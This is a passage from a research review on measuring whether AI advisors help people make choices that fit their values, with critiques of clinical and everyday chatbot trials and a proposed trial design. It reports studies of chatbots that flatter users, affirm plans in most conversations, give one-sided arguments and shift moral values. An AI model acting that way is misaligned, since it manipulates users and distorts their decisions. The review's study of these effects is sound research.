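The researchers then gave one of the jobs a better location. For half the students, Splendor was in a lively part of town and Bonnie's Best in a dull industrial area, and for the other half it was the reverse. When Splendor had the good location, 92% chose it, and when it had the bad one, 72% chose Bonnie's Best. Location is a good reason to prefer a job, but the students also changed their ratings of the other features. Those who chose Splendor found its office and commute more attractive than they had before they saw the offers, and the salary and holidays at Bonnie's Best less attractive. The weights they gave to office, commute and holidays moved in the same way. Simon and colleagues call these changes coherence shifts, because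 people's separate judgements come to favour the same option.

A second experiment, with another 80 students and no difference in location, tested whether students were only justifying a choice they had already made. The students were told to hold off deciding because one of the companies might be bought, and they rated everything again while they waited. Those leaning towards Bonnie's Best had already shifted their ratings in its favour, and their ratings changed little more once they had decided. The adjustment can therefore begin before people commit themselves, although the pattern was much weaker among students who chose Splendor.

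This kind of shift could change whether the woman with the job offer is counted as making a concordant choice. Her original weights favoured staying, by 17.0 to 14.2. Suppose she begins to lean towards moving, and her weight for income rises from 8 to 9 and for interesting work from 6 to 7, while family falls from 7 to 5 and low disruption from 3 to 2. Moving now scores 15.6 and staying 15.0. If she moves, her choice is discordant with the first set of weights but concordant with the second, although she has learned nothing new about either city.

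Such a reversal is probably uncommon. In a follow-up, *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) stress that coherence shifts strengthen preferences people already have, and that they have not observed a shift reversing one. But a modest shift can make a near-tie look like a clear match, so researchers who ask about values just after a choice will tend to overestimate concordance, even when the aid is a neutral leaflet.

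The job experiments also suggest another explanation for the results with the three language models. The conversations may have made the self-interested option look better for some specific reason, as the lively neighbourhood did, rather than changing people's values directly. Participants may then have rated their values to fit the advice they had just written. Rahman and colleagues cannot tell the two explanations apart because they have no record of which option each person recommended. The later values would match the choice under either explanation, so the concordance score would be the same.

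### Values that people form while deciding

There are good reasons to doubt the assumption, made so far, that the earlier answers are the true ones. Epstein and Peters (2009), in *Beyond Information*, argue that people have stable preferences about familiar things, such as what to do about a cold, but form them as they go in unfamiliar and frightening situations. Someone who has just learned that they have cancer may have no view on radiotherapy for a questionnaire to record. They build one from more basic beliefs, with help from doctors, family and friends.

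First reactions can also be mistaken. Epstein and Peters note that people who face a colostomy or paralysis sometimes report a better life afterwards than they would have predicted. If a patient rates avoiding a colostomy as 10 out of 10, then lowers the rating to 6 after hearing from people who live with one, the second rating is surely the better guide. If the 30 people in the invented example had changed their minds for this reason, the 100% figure would be the fair one. With the 70% figure, the advisor would score lower because it had helped people correct their first reactions.

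Helping people revise their first answers is arguably what values clarification is for. Witteman and colleagues say its possible aims include identifying the features that affect a person's preference and helping people recall values from long-term memory. An exercise that did either well would often change the weights. In an earlier version of the review, Fagerlin and colleagues (2013) also acknowledge that patients may become clear about their values only while talking to their doctors, and they leave open whether an exercise should come before, during or after that conversation.

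The objection is a strong argument against using the earlier answers alone, but a much weaker defence of the later ones, because an advisor can help people construct a preference badly. Epstein and Peters say that doctors influence patients by presenting a favoured option first, by talking about survival instead of death, and even by their tone of voice. They ask how a doctor would know whether a patient's preference had been constructed well or badly, and say that current models of shared decision-making do not fully answer such questions.

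A person's values can change without learning or manipulation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes between preferences that change because people learn or reflect and genuine changes in value, which leave a person no better informed. For example, someone may come to care more about their work over the years. No test of knowledge could show whether such a change was for the better, and it would be hard to praise or blame an advisor that encouraged it.

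A sensible compromise is to ask about values twice, first after people have read a neutral summary of the facts but before they talk to the advisor, and again after they talk. A patient would then know what a colostomy involves before giving the first rating, so any later change would be less likely to come from learning basic information. Rahman and colleagues likewise suggest measuring values before the interaction, independently of it or after a delay. With two sets of ratings, researchers could publish a concordance rate for each, along with the share of people whose values had shifted to favor a different option.

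Asking people to reflect on their values before they receive advice can itself change those values. People who have written down a number may also feel obliged to stick to it, which would hide some of the advisor's influence. Still, a trial that measures values only after the advice cannot detect that influence at all.

### Learning or steering

When the two sets of answers differ, researchers need to tell whether the person learned something or the advisor steered them. Repeating the questionnaire after a delay may not settle this. The test assumes that lessons last and nudges wear off, but in a follow-up, Simon and colleagues found that shifts can fade with no advisor present. In one experiment, 28 students had returned to their original ratings a week after choosing a job. In another, with 82 students, three of the four groups that made a choice had done so within 15 minutes.

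The effects of steering can also last. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate how immoral acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then tried to lower the ratings above 5 and raise those below. Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, the average rating for acts the chatbot had excused had fallen from 7.5 to 6.8. For acts it had condemned, which 26 people had discussed, the average had risen from 3.2 to 4.7. Participants found this chatbot no more or less convincing than one that chatted to them about other things.

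The chatbot always pushed participants towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way on their own. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation for the change, but the sample was small, and the chatbot openly argued a case, unlike the thinking partners in the American experiment. Even if the chatbot did cause the change, the fact that it lasted two weeks doesn't show that participants had thought it through.

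A delay is more useful for protecting people than for classifying the change. If the woman's weights favour staying again after a weekend, she will be glad she had not yet signed the contract, whether the advisor or her own excitement had changed her weights.

Researchers could also show people both sets of answers and ask which they stand by, and why. "I had forgotten that my mother can't travel" is a better sign than "it just feels right now". Participants in the two chatbot experiments rated how much they liked the advisor, which is a different question. Still, someone whose values have changed will judge the change by the new values, so they may sincerely endorse it even if the advisor steered them to it.

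Approval in the moment is poor evidence of endorsement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users might be losing touch with reality or with their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. Some users who had sent personal messages drafted by the model later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". It is therefore better to wait before asking people whether they endorse the change in their values, preferably until they have heard a good case for the other option.

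Comparing advisors gives more direct evidence. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analysed 336 Americans who each talked about defence spending with one of three chatbots. One chatbot was neutral, one framed the facts in favour of cuts and one framed them in favour of an increase. People's preferences moved in the direction of the chatbot they had talked to. All three chatbots gave the same accurate facts, so the difference must have come from the framing.

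Averages can hide part of such an effect. About a third of the conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favoured cuts hardened against its position, as did more than half of the liberals who talked to the chatbot that favoured an increase. An advisor could therefore push some people towards an option and others away from it while the group's average barely changed.

Each participant also talked to only one chatbot, so the result does not show that any particular person would have moved in either direction depending on the chatbot. To test that, researchers could have the same person discuss a decision with a second advisor that has the opposite emphasis, though the first conversation would still influence the second. Comparing popular models with each other would not be enough, because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people towards personal focus, which could reflect a shared bias.

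*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far an AI system can move someone's preferences from where they would have been without it, and how fast that difference can grow. Applying this limit doesn't require judging the person's reasons. It might catch an advisor that changes people's preferences a lot in a short time. But a patient who learns that antibiotics can treat appendicitis may also change their preferences a lot in a few minutes, and a cap on the size of the change would count against the advisor that told them.

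Researchers can mistake good advice for steering even when they compare advisors. Suppose one advisor asks the woman whether she has made any promises to her family, and she remembers telling her mother that she would stay nearby. Another advisor has the same facts about the job but doesn't ask about promises. She would stay after talking to the first advisor and move after talking to the second. A researcher who saw only her ratings could not tell whether the first advisor had asked a fair question or a slanted one.

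## Trials of AI advisors in clinics and in everyday life

Researchers who test language models as advisors have seldom asked people about their values before they received advice, and no published trial appears to have scored whether people's choices matched values they had stated beforehand. In clinics, researchers have mostly used the existing Decisional Conflict Scale. The largest trial of everyday advice instead asked people whether they had followed the advice and how they felt a few weeks later.

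### Five minutes with ChatGPT

In *Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation*, Wood, O'Sullivan and Tunitsky-Bitton (2026) randomly assigned 125 patients with prolapse, incontinence or other urinary symptoms to use ChatGPT-4o before their first visit to a specialist, after the visit, or not at all. Decisional conflict was low and did not differ significantly between the groups, either immediately or three months later. The groups also reported similar understanding of their diagnosis and similar satisfaction with the visit.

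The chatbot may still have had an effect that the trial missed. Each group had about 42 patients. If the scores had a standard deviation of 18 points, a comparison of one chatbot group with usual care had only about a 45% chance of detecting a fall of 7 points, roughly the effect the 2017 Cochrane review found for ordinary decision aids. Low scores also left the chatbot little room to improve on usual care, as in the kidney trial in Singapore.

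The chatbot also had little chance to work as a decision aid. According to Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry, *use of artificial intelligence by urogynecologic patients*, patients asked about their main problem and could send up to five follow-up messages, which was expected to take no more than five minutes. A conversation that short could easily end before the patient had compared any treatments or mentioned what mattered to them. The answers were also hard to read, at an American 11th- to 12th-grade level.

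Almost none of the patients in the trial had used a chatbot for a medical question before, but after three months, those in the two chatbot groups were more likely than the others to be using one at home. Wood and colleagues recruited patients in the second half of 2024. If the trial were run today, many patients in the control group would probably consult a chatbot on their own.

### Many comparisons among 51 patients

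Lum, Dallas-Orr and colleagues report more encouraging results in *Conversations in Health-Literacy using AI-Technology in OsteoArthritis (CHAT-OA)*. Before seeing a surgeon, patients with arthritis of the hip or knee used a chatbot that explained their condition and took account of their goals. After the consultation, they scored lower than patients without the chatbot on parts of the Decisional Conflict Scale about benefits (p = 0.029), the choice (p = 0.042) and decision making (p = 0.044). Their average score on the values-clarity subscale was also lower, at 8.3 against 22.6 (p = 0.041).

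These are preliminary results from 51 patients. The researchers planned to enrol 100, according to Tundra Space's *CHAT-OA*, a copy of the registry entry. All four p-values are just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the scale allows many comparisons. If Lum and colleagues tested all 16 items, the five subscales and the total, they made 22 comparisons. If the chatbot had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value under 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²², or 68%.

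People who agree with one item tend to agree with the others, so a single chance draw of patients can produce several low p-values at once. This makes four such results much more likely than if the comparisons were independent. The Bonferroni correction, a simple safeguard, divides the threshold by the number of tests. It would require a p-value below 0.0023 for 22 tests, or below 0.01 for the five subscales alone, and none of the four results meets either threshold.

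The gap in values clarity is also less dramatic than it looks, because agreeing with every statement gives a score of 25. On average, patients without the chatbot already felt fairly clear about their values, and those with it felt very clear. Yılmaz and colleagues found that an exercise could improve concordance without making people feel clearer, and people may also come to feel clearer without choosing more in line with their values. The subscale therefore cannot show whether surgery suited the 81% of patients who had a joint replaced.

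### A chatbot that recommended a genetic test

The largest differences come from the smallest trial, reported in *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* (Tundealao, Heidt and colleagues, 2026). It tested Alex, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, with patients who had had cancer and qualified for a test for inherited cancer risk. Alex explained the test using sources the researchers had vetted, and patients who wanted the test could get a kit by post. The comparison group received only a letter recommending an appointment with a genetic counsellor.

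| | Chatbot (15 patients) | Letter only (13 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Had the genetic test | 11 | 1 |
| Decisional conflict after six months | 33.4 | 53.3 |
| Regret after six months | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| Knowledge, out of 10 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

Tundealao and colleagues give no p-values for these scores because they designed the trial to test feasibility. The 20-point gap in decisional conflict has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 37 points, so the true difference could be trivial or very large.

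Even a real difference might have little to do with the quality of the decisions. Of the 11 people in the chatbot group who took the test, seven got a negative result and four got a result of uncertain significance. The researchers acknowledge that this reassurance probably contributed to the better scores. About 15 to 22% of people with these cancers carry a harmful variant, so the chance of finding none among 11 people is about 7 to 17%. A repeat of the trial would probably include someone who learns they carry a harmful variant, and that person might regret taking the test.

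Some people in the letter group may still have been deciding, and undecided people tend to score higher on the conflict scale. It is also unclear what undecided patients were thinking of when they answered questions about regret.

The knowledge scores are more worrying, because most patients in both groups would probably have scored below a pass mark of 6 out of 10. The informed-choice index would therefore count most of their choices as uninformed, yet the chatbot group reported much less conflict than the other group.

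Alex also favored testing. Some early users asked for more direct language, so the researchers had the chatbot describe testing as "highly recommended" instead of asking whether users wanted it. Others had found the prototype too forceful, so the researchers added an option to take more time. The wording is defensible because national guidelines recommend the test for these patients. But a persuasive chatbot could produce high uptake and low decisional conflict just as well as an informative one.

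A letter is a weak control. An earlier trial, listed in Epistemonikos' *Effectiveness of an Interactive Consulting System to Enhance Patients' Decision-making* (2023), set out to compare a chatbot with decision aid booklets among people with cataracts. A booklet is a better control because it informs patients, as the chatbot does, so it is easier to see what the conversation adds.

### Acknowledging a preference

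Some researchers have come closer to measuring concordance by examining the advice rather than the patient's choice. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a decision aid that used OpenAI's o3 model to suggest treatments for this joint disease, which begins in childhood. Three specialists rated its output for ten real cases. They rated it acceptable or better 97% of the time for acknowledging the patient's preferences, but only 70% of the time for treatment appropriateness and 60% for factual consistency.

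Acknowledging a preference is much easier than satisfying it. For example, a model's response can mention that a teenager hates injections and still recommend one. The specialists' recommendations also could not settle which treatment was best, because no two specialists agreed with each other in more than one case out of ten. The aid agreed with each specialist in one case out of ten.

*Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis* is a trial of an AI decision aid with decision quality as its main outcome. The aid does not seem to have been a language model. It predicted each patient's benefits and risks from a knee replacement, and the researchers recruited patients between February 2021 and November 2022, before chatbots like ChatGPT were in wide use.

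Knowledge is easier to test than values-choice concordance. The review *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* describes a randomized trial about coronary angiography, an examination of the heart's arteries. Patients who could ask GPT-3 about the procedure understood its risks better than those who had only a physician's explanation, although the two groups were about equally satisfied.

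### Three-quarters followed the advice

Outside the clinic, researchers can score some advice against a right answer, though not advice on a decision such as whether to change careers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 1,298 people in the UK read about a medical problem and chose what to do, with options from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers checked these choices against the answers of three physicians.

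The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, tested that more personal kind of advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 UK adults, who each picked health, careers or relationships as a topic, and randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions. In eight, people discussed a problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The model's instructions varied in how much they emphasized safety, whether they called for specific or general advice, and whether they included the person's details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth, people talked to the same model about a hobby or interest.

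Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the eight advice conditions reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about a hobby. The rate was slightly higher when the model had the person's details (77.7% against 73.6%). It did not clearly depend on the stakes, and 62% of people who rated their problem as very severe still reported following the advice. Luettgau and colleagues caution that people may have misremembered what they did or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

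Even if every report was accurate, these figures would not show that the advice was good. About six in ten people followed suggestions about their hobbies, which they may never have asked for. People also follow advice because it is easy or because it agrees with what they already planned. In an exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the model had flattered them, but the flattery may not have been the reason.

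Suppose again that 100 people ask whether to move to another city for a job. Moving fits the values of 50 of them, and staying fits the values of the other 50. Anyone who does not follow the advice does the opposite.

| What the advisor recommends | Who follows it | Advice followed | Choices that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, to everyone | 76% of people, whatever their values | 76% | 50% |
| The option that fits each person | 76% of people, whatever their values | 76% | 76% |
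| Moving, to everyone | Only the people it suits | 50% | 100% |

When following is unrelated to fit, as in the top two rows, the general formula is

share of choices that fit = *p* × *f* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*),

where *p* is the share of people whose values fit the recommendation and *f* is the share who follow it. If *p* is below one half, a more persuasive advisor makes things worse. The bottom row has the best result and the lowest rate of following, because people rejected the advice that didn't suit them.

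As a safety check in the trial, Luettgau and colleagues used a second model to block harmful replies. After reviewing the flagged messages, they judged that 0.09% of all messages might have contained harmful advice. But the professionals who rated examples to train that model showed only slight to fair agreement about how harmful a reply was (κ between 0.11 and 0.35). A safe reply can also conflict with a person's values, for example by urging someone who cares most about her family to take a job far away.

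The researchers did not measure concordance, so they could not tell why personal details made people more likely to follow the advice. The model may have used the details to find suggestions that suited people better, or to make unsuitable suggestions more persuasive. If it found better suggestions, more people should have ended up with choices that fitted the values they had stated before the conversation.

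### Well-being after two or three weeks

Luettgau and colleagues also combined ten questionnaires, about mood, sleep, social life and similar matters, into a single well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than people who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, both groups were roughly back where they began, having changed by about the same amount (difference −0.02, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). People who reported following the advice had improved more than those who did not, but this was equally true in the hobby group.

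This is decent evidence that one conversation with GPT-4o about a problem does not make people happier over the following weeks than a casual chat does. It is weaker evidence about the decisions they made. Few people can change careers in three weeks, and in Levitt's coin-toss experiment the estimated benefit of a big change was clear after six months but not after two.

A choice can also fit someone's values yet make them less happy. If the woman with the job offer stays because she promised to look after her mother, her well-being score may well fall, even though she would make the same choice again. An advisor that talked her out of keeping the promise might score better on this measure.

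An average near zero could hide that the advice helped some people and harmed others. The researchers checked for this by counting people whose symptoms of depression or anxiety had clearly worsened. About 6 to 8% had worsened in every condition, which makes a large hidden harm unlikely. However, most unsuitable choices would not show up in these symptoms.

This trial used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI has since replaced it and the models in the clinic trials with stronger ones. Newer models probably make fewer factual mistakes, but they could be more persuasive, and neither change guarantees that their advice fits what a person cares about.

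### What people did with real money

Luettgau and colleagues could not observe what people would have done without advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) included a group that received none. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much to give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, a newer model that OpenAI has also since superseded, and others with another participant. After exclusions, 572 people remained, including those who acted as advisors.

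People rated the AI as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, by more than 0.9 standard deviations on each. Yet they gave £25.80 on average after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The results don't rule out an effect, since AI advice could still have reduced the amount given by about £10 compared with no advice. But they show that people can rate one advisor much more highly than another without acting very differently.

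The AI affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors, which may explain how an advisor could be popular without changing much. If an advisor endorses whatever each person already intends, people will follow its advice at a very high rate, but it will have no influence on what they do. People also rated advisors who agreed with them as less manipulative.

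The AI's choice when tested alone was a poor guide to the advice it gave in conversation. When Maier and colleagues put the decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90.

Average donations could be similar even if people moved in opposite directions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) checked for this by asking 1,500 people which way they were leaning before each decision. Across 30 tasks, from forecasting the stock market to sharing money, their chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that it gave people enough new information to outweigh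 its sycophancy.

In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. In tasks that depend on people's preferences, Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that they could not measure decision quality directly, so they asked people how confident they were that they had made the best decision for themselves. Confidence rose by 0.12 standard deviations.

Confidence also rose in the tasks with correct answers, where accuracy improved too, so the increase may well reflect better judgement. But one-sided arguments could also raise confidence, just as they could lower a decisional conflict score. A person's initial leaning can't show which explanation is right, because it is a first guess about which option to choose, and someone who moves away from it may be moving towards or away from their values.

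### Good choices for the wrong reasons

A concordance score would fill much of this gap, but one based only on the choice would ignore the reasons behind it. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, examined the choice and the reasons separately. They gave 121 people in the US and the UK a questionnaire about their values and then eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three chatbots. GPT-5.5 had written the replies in advance.

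One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a presentation. The table shows the replies for someone who puts caring for people close to them above achievement. It also shows how often participants picked each kind of advisor across all eight dilemmas.

| Advisor matches the person's | Recommendation | Reason | Picked | If the person follows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
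| Choice and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% | Concordant |
| Choice only | Go to the party | It shows competence and helps your reputation | 29% | Concordant |
| Reasons only | Stay at home | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | 40% | Discordant |

When participants picked an advisor to ask about a similar decision, they preferred the one that had used the participants' own values to argue for the opposite option. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative put in terms they care about.

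The evidence that people had a preference about the advisors' reasons is rather weak. Two of the three advisors recommended the option that fitted the person's values, so people who wanted that recommendation had to split their picks between them. Together those two received 60% of picks, not far below the 67% expected if everyone had picked at random. Between them, matching reasons made no clear difference (31% against 29%). No advisor gave both a recommendation that didn't fit the person's values and reasons that didn't match them, so the experiment cannot show whether people liked the most popular advisor's reasons or its recommendation.

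Some participants may also have agreed with that recommendation. Park and colleagues judged which option fitted each person by their answers to the general questionnaire, not by what they would have done. Someone who cares deeply about friends may still stay at home before an important presentation.

Participants then considered the same advisors for new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job candidates, without seeing what the advisors would write. They no longer preferred the reasons-only advisor to the one that matched on both counts, after a shift of 12.9 percentage points towards the latter, and no advisor was clearly ahead. They could now also decline all three, and did so in 12% of cases when the advisor would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them.

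These choices between advisors were hypothetical, so they show whom people thought they would rely on, not whether they would follow the advice. Of the third of people with the strongest priorities, 17% refused even a consultation, compared with 5% of the third with the weakest. If an advisor's concordance rate counts only people willing to use it, the rate could therefore leave out many of those who know best what they want.

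A score based only on choices would treat the choice-only advisor as equal to the one that matched on both counts. But someone who goes to the party for her reputation may change her mind when she hears that nobody from work will be there, whereas that news should make no difference if she goes because she cares about her friend. The woman with the job offer could also change her mind later if an advisor persuades her to stay because a better offer will come along. Staying fits her values, but the argument gives her no reason to refuse the better offer, even if it is just as far from her family.

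The score would also penalize the reasons-only advisor whenever someone followed its advice. This may be unfair, since the friend might prefer a relaxed dinner next week to an exhausted guest tonight. But many participants ranked concern for others above personal success, and the advisor often argued to them that the self-interested option was kind. That argument can offer a useful new perspective or a welcome excuse. The two would be even harder to tell apart if the conversation also made people care more about success, as it did in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues.

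## How an AI advisor could be tested with these measures

Researchers could test an AI advisor against values that people stated beforehand, mostly using existing measures. The trial of a job-move advisor described here is an illustration, and its results are invented.

### A trial about job moves

Each participant has a real job offer in another city and a few weeks to answer it. The trial has four steps:

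1. Everyone reads the same neutral summary of what a move involves. They then rate how much each attribute matters to them and how well moving and staying do on it. The advisor never sees these ratings.
2. Researchers randomly assign people to three groups. One group gets no advisor. The other two talk to versions of the same language model that give the same facts, but one version dwells on the case for moving and the other on the case for staying.
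3. Researchers record what each person chooses.
4. Everyone rates their values again after three months and answers questions about regret after a year.

Hiding the ratings from the advisor prevents circular scoring, in which an aid recommends the option that researchers will later count as correct.

The first ratings give each person a values score, *V*, which is the weighted total for moving minus the weighted total for staying. For the woman with the job offer, this is 14.2 − 17.0 = −2.8. Dividing by the standard deviation among participants puts the scores on a common scale. If the standard deviation is 2.8, her score is −1. A score of 0 means the options are tied.

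If option A is moving, the researchers can then fit the model

logit P(choose A) = *a* + *bV* + *cZ*.

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so a probability of 50% has a logit of 0 and one of 88% has a logit of 2. *Z* is ½ for people who got the version that dwells on moving and −½ for those who got the other. The coefficient *b* measures how closely people's choices follow the values they started with, and *c* measures how much their choices depend on which version they got. For people without an advisor, the researchers fit the same model without *Z*.

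The table shows the share of people who would move under four invented results, with *a* set to 0 and *V* equal to 1 for half the participants and −1 for the other half.

| | *b* | *c* | *V* = 1, moving stressed | *V* = 1, staying stressed | *V* = −1, moving stressed | *V* = −1, staying stressed | Choices that fit *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advisor | 0.8 | – | 69% | 69% | 31% | 31% | 69% |
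| Helps | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% | 12% | 12% | 88% |
| Steers | 0.8 | 2 | 86% | 45% | 55% | 14% | 65% |
| Helps and steers | 2 | 2 | 95% | 73% | 27% | 5% | 84% |

A good advisor has a large *b* and a *c* near zero, because its users' choices depend on their own values and hardly at all on its emphasis. Concordance alone would be a poor way to find such an advisor. The advisor that only steers has a concordance of 65%, 4 points below no advisor, although its emphasis changes the share of people who move by 41 percentage points. The advisor that both helps and steers has almost as high a concordance as the one that only helps.

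The test needs a group without an advisor because people follow their values to some extent anyway. If an advisor endorsed whatever each user was leaning towards, its *c* would be near zero and its *b* might look good, but *b* would probably be no higher than in the group without an advisor, since those people would follow their leanings too.

### What the coefficients can miss

Since *c* compares the two versions only with each other, it cannot detect a bias they share. If both made people care more about their careers, as all three models did in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, *a* would be higher than in the group without an advisor. But *a* could also be higher because people had learned something.

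Because the researchers also create the difference in emphasis themselves, a large *c* shows that a slanted version of the advisor could sway people, not that the ordinary version does. A small *c* might only mean that the slant was too faint to notice. Independent readers would have to check the transcripts to see whether the slant was noticeable and whether both versions gave the same facts, since a language model writes each reply afresh.

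*V* depends heavily on the list of attributes. In *The Role of Personalised Choice in Decision Support* (2016), Salkeld, Cunich and colleagues tested two versions of an online aid with 1,447 Australian men who were considering a blood test for prostate cancer. Both calculated a weighted sum, but one used five fixed attributes, including survival and sexual problems. The other let men choose from those five and five more, including regret and the burden on carers. The calculation favoured the blood test for 4.7% of men with the fixed list and 61.5% of men with the longer one.

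A swing like that in the job trial would reverse the sign of *V* for most participants. Letting people add their own attributes would help, and so would recalculating *b* with different lists. A good advisor might even lower *b* by reminding people of something the questionnaire had left out. The estimate of *c* is safer because the trial assigned versions at random, whatever the questionnaire contained.

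The trial would also raise an ethical problem because it would give slanted advice to people with real offers. Researchers could protect participants by recording what they intend to do, then showing them the other version of the advice before they sign anything. But *c* would then apply to intentions, which did not last in the breast-screening trial.

### How many people it would take

To compare the share of concordant choices in two groups, researchers need about

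*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people in each. Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the expected shares, and 7.85 is the constant for 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size) at the usual 5% threshold for significance.

| Difference to detect | People per group | Three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 45% against 28% concordant | 122 | 366 |
| 20% against 16% discordant | About 1,440 | About 4,320 |

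The first row uses the gap between aids and usual care in the Cochrane review. The second uses 4 percentage points, the average effect of adding a values exercise. The job trial should be sized for a gap closer to the second, because *V* does not include knowledge, which probably produced much of the Cochrane gap. Pooling the two advisor versions and comparing them with no advisor would reduce the number of people needed to about 1,115 per group. It would still be hard to find that many people with a job offer in another city, and some would not answer the later surveys.

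Small trials are particularly bad at showing that an advisor does not steer. With 122 people per version, the difference between versions in the share of people who move has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. An advisor whose emphasis changed one decision in ten could easily produce a *c* that was not statistically significant. Researchers should instead decide in advance how much influence they would tolerate, such as 5 points, and require the whole confidence interval to lie within that limit. With 1,440 people per version, the margin is just under 4 points, so an advisor could pass only if the observed difference was about 1 point or less.

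### Ties that should stay ties

Some test cases should have options that are equally good, so that an advisor gets credit for leaving the person uncertain. Written cases are better for this than real participants with a *V* near 0, because a slightly different rating from a real participant would break the tie. For example, if the woman with the job offer expects to come home most weekends, both options score 17.0. A participant could play her in a conversation with the advisor, then say whether moving is better for her, staying is better, or the two are about equal.

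The test also needs cases with a clear answer. An advisor that makes every choice sound obvious would get all the clear cases right and all the ties wrong, and one that hedges about everything would do the reverse. If half the cases are ties, both would score 50%, and an advisor would have to tell ties from clear cases to do better.

Steering is also easiest to see among people whose values favor neither option. With a *c* of 2, 73% of them move when the advisor stresses moving and 27% move when it stresses staying. This does little to lower concordance, since either choice fits their values, but it shows how readily people adopt the advisor's emphasis when they have no strong reason of their own to choose one option.

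### Choices that no score can settle

If two jobs are equally good, an extra £500 a year makes one of them better. But someone choosing between becoming a doctor and becoming a philosopher may think neither career is better, and still think so if one of them paid an extra £500 a year. Some philosophers, notably Ruth Chang, call such options "on a par", meaning that they are comparable and roughly as valuable as each other, but so different in kind that neither is better and they aren't equal.

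In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) examines what an AI system can contribute to such a choice. On Chang's account, the existing reasons do not settle the choice, and people can either drift into an option or commit to one. Committing means giving oneself a new reason, for example by resolving to be a person who takes responsibility for others' well-being. An AI system can help by prompting reflection, or by writing something that the person recognises as a reason and adopts. In Villiger's view, people who simply accept the system's verdict have not committed to anything.

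Villiger does not discuss concordance, but on this account, if the options were on a par beforehand, neither fitted the person's values better, so neither choice could be the concordant one. A weighted sum would still score one option higher. Ratings taken after the choice would favour the chosen option because the person had committed to it, and this would look like perfect concordance. Villiger also points out that behaviour cannot distinguish commitment from prior preference, since someone who has committed to tennis over football acts just like someone who always preferred tennis.

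Philosophers disagree about whether options are ever on a par. Some think that hard choices are hard only because people do not know enough about the options. If they are right, a correct score exists and the questionnaire failed to measure it. Researchers running the job trial would not have to settle this. They could ask people who are torn whether a slightly higher salary would decide the matter, and report those who say no separately instead of counting half of them as mismatches.

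Choices that the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative, such as becoming a parent, raise a different difficulty. People cannot know what it is like to be a parent until they are one, and becoming one may change what they care about. A rating made beforehand is therefore a guess, and one made afterwards may reflect different values. Decision theory has no rule for how much weight each rating should get. Villiger argues that AI predictions cannot solve this problem, because a prediction based on other parents reflects their values, and one based on the user's own messages and past choices does not draw on any experience of parenthood.

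Most job moves are not like this, though emigrating for the first time might be. For such choices, researchers could publish a concordance rate for each set of ratings, but neither rate would be the correct one. They could still test what people knew. They could also still estimate the influence of the advisor's emphasis by comparing how many people moved with each version, which doesn't require *V*. That influence would be harder to interpret, because when options are on a par, two versions that suggest different reasons may lead people to different commitments, and on Villiger's account some of those commitments would be the users' own.

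### Whose weights count

A trial could find that an advisor improves knowledge and raises *b* but also increases regret. Whether that counts as success depends on how much weight each result gets. Dowie, Kaltoft and Rajput (2020) argue in *Measures of Decision Aid Quality Are Preference-Sensitive and Interest-Conflicted* that there is no neutral way to decide this, because anyone who selects and weights the components of a quality measure, including themselves, builds in their own preferences.

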